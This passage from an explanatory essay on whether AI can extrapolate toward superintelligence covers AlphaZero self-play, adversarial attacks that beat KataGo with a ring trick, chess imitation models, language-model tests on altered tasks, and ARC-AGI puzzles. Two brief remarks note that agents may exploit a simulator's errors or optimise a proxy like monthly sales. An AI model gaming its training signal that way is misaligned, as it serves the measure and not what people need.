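3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
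4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares of visits, π, and its values come closer to the actual result, z.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the penalty for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 2%. The bonus eventually leads the search to try it, the positions beyond it turn out to have high values, and later simulations keep returning to it. If the move ends up with 800 of the 1,600 visits, its training target is 50%, and the next network will propose it far more often.

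After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

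Much of the program's strength came from search. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. If the scale holds over a gap this large, the full program would win more than 100,000 games for each one it lost to its network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than 2. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialized chips generated games at once. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 28 games to 0, with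 72 draws, and Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, because AlphaZero's network directed its search to the most promising moves.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a newer chess network that significantly outperforms AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation.

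### Why self-play needed no large leap

A program that learns by self-play creates its own training distribution. The latest network guides the moves, so the training games contain the kinds of positions its current play leads to. The search explores slightly beyond those positions, and when it finds better moves, the next games shift towards them. Over millions of games, play moved very far from the random moves of the first hour, but each network only had to handle positions similar to those that it or its recent predecessors had trained on. Most positions in a new game did not exactly match earlier ones, so the network still had to generalize. On Chollet's scale this is local generalization, because the game itself never changed.

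The training distribution also moved away from human play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although these are among the first things human players learn. The new corner variations were already common in its training data by the time it used them in a match, which is a counterexample to the premise that training data contains only things humans have done.

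Search could replace insight because checking a move was much easier than coming up with it. The network only had to give a good move some small probability, and search could then find it. The rules determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end, so every finished game can be used to correct the network's judgement. A network can first learn to judge positions a few moves from the end, then use those judgements to learn to judge slightly earlier ones.

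However, most simulations stop long before the end of the game and rely on the network's estimate of the position reached. If the network misjudges a class of positions that rarely occur in its games, further search may repeat the error many times before correcting it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. An early adversary got KataGo to end the game too soon, but a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass stopped this completely.

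A later adversary was much harder for KataGo to beat. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player in general and loses to human amateurs.

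The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. That estimate often drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

Humans can use the method too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used such attacks to beat several more leading programs.

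KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win reliably, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after another year of training, along with two others. They trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and separately built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each program.

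| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

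Training against attacks made KataGo harder to beat. With modest search, the nine-round version almost always beat the earlier adversaries it had trained against. One new adversary won 81% of games against it when it used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring, but of a different size or with different stones inside. Human players find these variants about equally easy to answer, while KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

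KataGo was therefore superhuman despite being poor at extrapolation. Its failure was in one respect worse than a failure on unfamiliar positions, because it persisted after training on many examples of rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Playing an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore odd positions. The vision transformer result shows that KataGo's type of network is not the only possible cause, but Tseng and colleagues did not test an alternative to self-play.

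The weakness had almost no effect on ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. No human champion has faced an opponent that trained against a frozen copy of her mind, so nobody knows what such an opponent would find. Whether KataGo greatly exceeds human performance at Go depends on whether one judges it by its average results or its worst ones, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not specify which matters.

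Chess networks that play without search also get weaker in unfamiliar positions. Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, so memorized openings are of little use. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a small network was rated 2054 in ordinary fast chess but only 1539 in this variant, although ratings in two variants are not strictly comparable. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested a network 30 times larger on positions very different from its training games. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. In Fischer random chess it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search. The rules of chess seem to carry over to new positions more easily than good strategy does.

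### A chess model that outplayed the people it imitated

A program can also surpass the humans it imitates without self-play or search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without seeing the board or being told the rules. Three models trained on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. In matches against Stockfish at reduced strength, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

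The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses moves as often as its training predicts them. If k players have average scores R₁ to Rₖ, and the model copies an equal mixture of them, its score is

(R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k,

which cannot exceed the best player's score. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

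Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that imitates these players plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at a temperature near zero, because each mistake is chosen by only 10% of players. If the 60% all made the same mistake, the model would make it every time at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature therefore removes errors that differ between players but reinforces those they share. It also cannot make the model choose a move that no player in the data would consider.

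Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little in most. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Very few positions after about the fifteenth move occur in more than one game, so the network had to combine players' moves from similar positions, which again takes local generalization.

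Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data, since the stronger players chose more similar moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, presumably because the weaker player also lacks knowledge. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

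Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish this cancelling of errors from two other ways to outperform every source. They trained a language model on text by simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts was right about only a fifth of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also outperform every expert by selecting the right one for each subject, if experts write more about what they know well, or by combining knowledge from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

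Under these definitions, only combining knowledge involves questions outside the training data. Cancelling errors and selecting sources may be enough to make a system more knowledgeable across many fields than any single person. But superintelligence requires going far beyond the best specialists in their own subjects, and these two methods would not take a system that far.

### The case for learning from experience

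David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI in general should now move from imitation to practice, as Go programs did. They think progress is slowing because developers are using up the supply of human data, and that future systems will gain superhuman abilities mainly from data they generate by acting. Such systems would learn over long periods instead of in short conversations, act on and observe their environment directly, and plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

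Its rewards would come from measured results in the environment. This matters most for unprecedented work, because a person scoring a proposal in advance may reject a good idea that looks wrong. With rewards based on results, the system can still be rewarded for that idea, just as a Go program is rewarded for winning with a move that no professional would have played.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), the company reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

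Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Silver and Sutton would let a system practise unfamiliar tasks instead of expecting it to do them well at once. But Go is unusually well suited to practice because its exact rules let a program work out what follows from a move without making it. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules to plan, but it still practised in games that took almost no resources to play.

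Such fast practice is harder to achieve in other fields. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, or about 19 per second. The same number of day-long experiments, run one after another, would take more than 13,000 years. A simulator can shorten such experiments, but only where people already understand the subject well enough to build an accurate one. An agent that practises in an inaccurate simulator may become very good at exploiting the simulator's errors.

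A game of Go also ends with a clear winner, whereas a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and may succeed by luck. If a developer instead trains an agent on a quicker measure, such as this month's sales, the agent learns to raise those sales, which may not be what the business needs.

Even a reliable final result doesn't show which actions caused it. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better target for every move. *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, points out that the simplest methods of reinforcement learning on language models have to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens in an attempt led to its score. This helps explain Sutskever's point that models learn little from each attempt.

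Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with a good set of tests come closest to the conditions in Go, because a computer can easily check each attempt. But a proof checker only determines whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving. In most other work, practice can reduce the need for extrapolation but not remove it. KataGo had a perfect simulator and an exact scoring rule, but its practice still missed a kind of position that a human could learn to exploit. An agent in the physical world will meet many more situations it has never practised, and in some of them, such as a first crewed landing on another planet, it must succeed on the first attempt.

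## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Opponents exposed KataGo's weakness by leading it into positions that rarely occur in ordinary play. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by taking a task that a model does well, changing one feature of it and measuring how far performance falls. If the model has learned the rule behind the task, its performance should fall only a little. A large fall suggests that it learned something narrower, unless the change also made the task harder. Most disputes about these experiments are over whether it did.

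### New combinations of known parts

The method is older than language models. In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that ordinary neural networks do not extend a rule beyond their "training space", the region of possible inputs that their examples cover. His paper *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) discusses networks that learn to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. A person who sees 1010 map to 1010 and 0100 map to 0100 will map 1111 to 1111, but the network typically answers 1110. This happens because training adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, and the last digit was 0 in every example.

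Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018) built a larger test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, networks translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. They then trained networks on other verbs in every combination but on "jump" only by itself. These networks could translate "walk twice" but correctly translated only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump". Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions correctly translated at most 21% of the commands that required longer sequences.

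These small networks were trained only on SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model solved more than 99% of the length test after seeing 14 examples of how to break commands into parts. But the prompt supplied the method, and SCAN had been public for four years, so it may have been in the model's training data.

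In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small language models from scratch on artificial data. Each task applied two operations in turn to a short string of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other rotated the order of the letters. The models wrote out the intermediate string before the answer, as reasoning models write out their working. They got every answer right on pairs of operations seen in training, but only 0.01% right on a new pairing of familiar operations. A little extra training on the new pairing quickly fixed this. The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training.

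Zhao and colleagues concluded that written-out reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. The evidence is very clear for their own models. But a network trained on only two operations is unlikely to learn the general skill of applying any operation after any other, and large models train on an enormous variety of combinations. The premise that larger models still extrapolate poorly therefore needs evidence from large models.

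### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each problem. Most of the more than 20 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

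The drop was small for the strongest models, averaging under one percentage point for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chance alone would cause larger differences between versions. A model that solves 90% of such problems in the long run will score below 87% or above 93% on about a quarter of 100-problem sets.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried a second change, adding a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, and this had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by more than 65 points for a small Microsoft model, by about 32 for GPT-4o and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

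Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. A milder explanation is that almost every number in a school problem matters, so a model learns to use them all, as a pupil might. Either way, the models had learned a habit from school problems that does not hold elsewhere. Performance fell less for o1-preview, which suggests that reasoning training weakened the habit, and models from 2024 are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

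### Longer versions of the same puzzle

The best-known dispute began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow without any change in the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
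- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces swap sides along a row with one free space, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N clients and their N bodyguards cross in a small boat, and no client may be near another bodyguard unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models and to closely related models that answer without long reasoning, and used a simulator to check every move. The pairs included DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi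 with five disks and never solved it with ten.

Two further findings suggested that running out of tokens did not fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they were far below their token limits. And when the prompt contained the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. Performance also varied between puzzles. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong within about five moves on a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data.

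Alex Lawsen, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need some 10,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds Claude's limit of 64,000. That limit explains failure at thirteen disks but not at ten, unless the model also lists the moves several times in its working. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop because the list was too long, and the scoring counted this as failure. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, several models produced one. They clearly knew the algorithm, though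 many textbooks have printed that program.

The other objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs cannot cross, yet the simulator marked the models wrong for failing to get them across. This was an error in the experiment, but it does not explain the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models easily handled more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when allowed to give the solution a few moves at a time. The River Crossing collapse at large sizes was therefore an artefact of unsolvable puzzles, while the Hanoi collapse was at least partly real.

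Even a real collapse could come from a constant error rate rather than a failure to understand the puzzle beyond some size. A model that makes one wrong move in 200, whatever the size, will finish five disks without an error 86% of the time, seven disks 53% of the time and ten disks 0.6% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) targeted such errors by having a small model make one move per call, using a strategy supplied in the prompt, and choosing each move by a vote among repeated samples. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks. A constant error rate does not explain some of Apple's results, especially the shrinking effort and the early mistakes in River Crossing.

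Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested newer models on a puzzle without a familiar solution to recall. They generated random logical formulas made of many clauses. Each clause has a switch and three of twelve input bits, and it is active when the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of clauses are active. The model receives the first g clauses and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs, and must name the three bits in the next clause. To do so, it calculates what the known clauses contribute to each row, removes that contribution and finds the three bits that explain what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

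| Model | Known clauses | Correct without tools | Correct when it can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with tools were server errors. The benefit came from running the code. In a separate test, two smaller Qwen models solved one step with a program. Koplow and colleagues then switched off code execution but left the program in view, and both models got the next step right less than 1% of the time, even after three chances to revise.

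Koplow and colleagues describe the task as reasoning outside the training distribution, since a random formula is very unlikely to appear in any corpus. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten formulas with 15 clauses, which were just as new to it as those with 255. The longer formulas require more exact calculation. With 255 known clauses, about half the switches are on in each row, so the model must check some 4,000 clauses across the 32 rows, and a single mistake can make a row wrong. The collapse is good evidence that even recent models cannot reliably carry out long calculations in their own text, but weaker evidence about whether they can handle unfamiliar ideas.

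### Familiar problems in rare programming languages

Changing a task's notation can make it unfamiliar without changing its logic. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short programming problems in five "esoteric" languages, designed as curiosities. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, while programs in Shakespeare are written as plays. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 tagged with the esoteric language Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

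The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in the esoteric languages, with the full language manual in the prompt, was 11.2%. GPT-5.4 achieved this in Befunge-98, whose programs run in four directions across a grid, after up to five rounds of corrections based on error messages. In these languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels, and none solved any in Whitespace.

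One of the easiest problems asks for the sum of two whole numbers. In Python it takes two lines:

```
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a + b)
```

Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, read or print one character, and repeat a loop until a cell is zero. Sharma and Chopra give this as a model's first attempt:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

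The program reads two characters into neighbouring cells, adds the second to the first and prints the result. The plan is right, but the program does not add the numbers under the language's rules. Given "5 7", it reads the character 5, whose code is 53, and then the space, whose code is 32, so it prints character 85, a capital U, instead of 12. The hidden tests also include −50 plus −25 and 999 plus 1, but a cell can hold only values from 0 to 255.

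The model's knowledge of arithmetic, including how to add column by column and carry a digit, still applies in Brainfuck. Its knowledge of character codes also applies, though the model may fail to use it. But Python has built-in support for converting text to numbers and back, handling minus signs, and storing and naming large values. A Brainfuck programmer has to build all of this from eight commands while keeping track of where each digit is. The Brainfuck problem is therefore much harder as well as less familiar, and the gap between 100% and 11.2% reflects both differences.

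Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data, and argue that models do well on far harder problems in familiar notation. They accept that only a controlled experiment, with an invented language of matched difficulty, could establish the cause. Their counts do not fully fit the explanation, since Whitespace has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86) but much worse results. For Brainfuck, the paper lists three of the benchmark's own problems as the worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4 solved only two of the 80 problems with that prompt, so either the list is wrong or the model failed to copy at least one solution it had been given.

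Scores rose sharply once models could run their programs. In March 2026, the project's website, EsoLang-Bench, listed 13.8% as the best score for a coding agent in Brainfuck. By June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported 98.8% for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, with unlimited test runs and three submissions per problem. Every model had previously failed in Whitespace, but it was now the easiest of the four languages, with three agents scoring 100%.

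The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. On the addition problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, it could name the cells and reuse one routine for carrying digits. When Sharma and colleagues forbade such generators, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 had solved only 5 with a few rounds of feedback, so being able to experiment helped even without generators.

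Other agents did not benefit so easily. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although all six agents score within seven points of one another on a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use a generator. It solved 64 when given a small library of working generator code that contained no solutions. Carrying out the right strategy was evidently a bigger obstacle than knowing it.

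Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on how the task is defined. The best agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one without being told to, as a human programmer would. But the familiar part was writing Python, where their training is densest. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages lie outside the training data, which they could not inspect. For the argument about superintelligence, the result weakens the inference that a system cannot do a task because its model cannot do it without tools, at least where a program can run the attempt and show what went wrong.

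### Finding the rule behind a sequence

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his co-authors doubt that tests drawn from human work can measure superintelligence. Their alternative builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple a sequence is by the length of the shortest program that generates it. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) gave models number sequences of increasing complexity and asked them to predict missing digits or to write a formula or program that generates the sequence. A model that has not found the rule can only print the numbers back, rather than give a short program that generates them.

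As the sequences became more complex, the models' formulas grew longer and less structured, and often just repeated the sequence. In a separate test with simple binary sequences, the forecasting model Lag-Llama predicted the last digit correctly 70% of the time, while two others barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. King's College London's announcement of the preprint, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), added that newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. It quoted Marcus calling language models "brittle, erratic, and deeply dependent on the specific data they memorise".

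The idea suits the question well, because finding a short rule makes extrapolation possible. The scoring is less convincing, because the shortest program is sometimes one that just prints the sequence. In Python, printing "1 2 4 8" takes 16 characters, while computing the same powers of two takes about twice as many. A printed answer is evidence against a model only when a shorter program exists. No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use an approximation that some of them developed. They also use this method as the standard that the forecasting models fail to match. Zenil also founded a company that sells related technology. The language models in the published experiments include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the results do not show how current models would do.

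In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil said that superintelligence means being flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. This is far stricter than Bostrom's definition, which requires only a large advantage over humans. Zenil also conceded that pattern matching with more data had gone further than he expected. He credited recent successes in mathematics partly to systems that combine language models with symbolic software, an approach he had long recommended.

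### What mistakes on easy tasks imply

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against treating a model's miscounting of kiwis as evidence that it does not really reason. The inference is natural because a person who can prove theorems but miscounts kiwis would be very unusual. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. Any single score would need weights for those goals and environments, and equally reasonable weights would rank the same systems differently.

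Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to human limitations, such as a tiny working memory and an inability to calculate a hundred digits of pi mentally. Few people could dictate the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, yet nobody concludes that people cannot reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and capable of surprising errors even where it excels. Such errors do not on their own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The same argument weakens optimistic claims, because a machine's success on an intelligence test designed for humans is little evidence of what else it can do.

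Marcus had already responded to the comparison with human failings in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), his commentary on the Apple paper. He agreed that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but pointed out that people built computers to do reliably what people cannot. In his view, a general AI should combine human adaptability with a machine's precision, and a model that cannot follow a simple known algorithm offers neither. The later results with code execution address much of this objection, since a model that writes and runs a program gets the precision from the computer.

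Sceptics have a stronger reply, that the errors follow a pattern. If errors become more common as tasks move away from the training data, they predict failure in the unfamiliar areas where a superintelligence would have to excel. SCAN and the experiments of Zhao and colleagues fit that pattern closely. The evidence from large models is more mixed. Changing the numbers barely affected the best models in 2024, and long formulas caused trouble because of their length. The strange-intelligence argument also needs a limit, because a defender could excuse any failure as one more blind spot. Counting failures across a broad set of useful tasks, chosen in advance, would provide one.

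The harm a mistake does also depends on whether anyone notices it. When a Brainfuck program prints a U instead of 12, the agent can see the error and try again. When a model wrongly subtracts five kiwis from a total because they are small, it gets 185, a plausible answer that produces no error message. In unfamiliar research, plausible mistakes do more harm than obvious ones because fewer people know enough to spot them.

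## The ARC-AGI tests of learning new tasks, 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests set tasks with new rules, rather than familiar tasks with one feature changed. The test-taker has to work out the rules from a few examples or by experiment. The name is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI). François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, released a second in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. Language models scored close to zero on each version at first. The best now score above 90% on all three, although on the newest they need software that preserves their reasoning from one move to the next.

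### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet introduced the tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that also contains his scale of generalization. He held that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough practice or enough hand-written knowledge. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go, but only after playing far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, his measure is the average over a range of tasks of

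(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Generalizing is difficult when a solution that fits the practice material helps little in the test. Suppose two programs with almost no built-in knowledge reach the same level at a game, one after 100 matches and the other after 100,000. By this measure, the first is about a thousand times as intelligent at that game.

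Because Chollet defines the quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, the formula cannot be used to rank real systems exactly. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They require only "core knowledge", ideas common to almost all people, such as counting, movement and the persistence of objects. Everyone also gets the same small amount of experience with each puzzle, two to six worked examples.

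Under Bostrom's definition, a system that greatly outperformed people would be superintelligent even if it had needed a thousand times as much practice. Inefficient learning is an obstacle mainly where practice is scarce or expensive, or where a new task must go well the first time.

### A puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells wide and high. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then receives a new grid and must produce its partner exactly. In this small invented puzzle, digits stand for colours and dots for the background:

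```
Example 1
2 2 . . .        2 2 . . .
2 2 . . .   ->   2 2 . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
. . . 3 .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
2 2 . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .   ->   . . . . .
. . . 3 .        . . . 3 .
. . . 3 3        . . . 3 3

Test
. 4 4 4 .
. . . 4 .   ->   ?
2 . . . .
2 . . 3 .
```

The first example fits several rules: keep colour 2, keep the shape in the top left corner, delete single cells, or keep the largest shape. In the second, a two-cell shape of colour 2 disappears from the top left corner, which rules out all but the last of these. The test answer therefore keeps only the four cells of colour 4. Keeping every shape of three or more cells also fits both examples, but it gives the same answer.

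A system cannot solve such a puzzle by linking the rule to a colour, since colour 4 appears in neither example. It has to find a description in terms of shapes and sizes. As with Goodman's "grue", the examples alone give no reason to prefer that description.

### Scores on the picture puzzles

The first competition took place in 2020. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% that year and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Competitors did better that year with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle before the network answers, and the best reached 53.5%.

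OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with much more computation. OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the private puzzles used different rules. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This supports the premise that scaling up pretraining does not fix poor extrapolation, but the success of reasoning models shows that another change to the same kind of network could help a lot.

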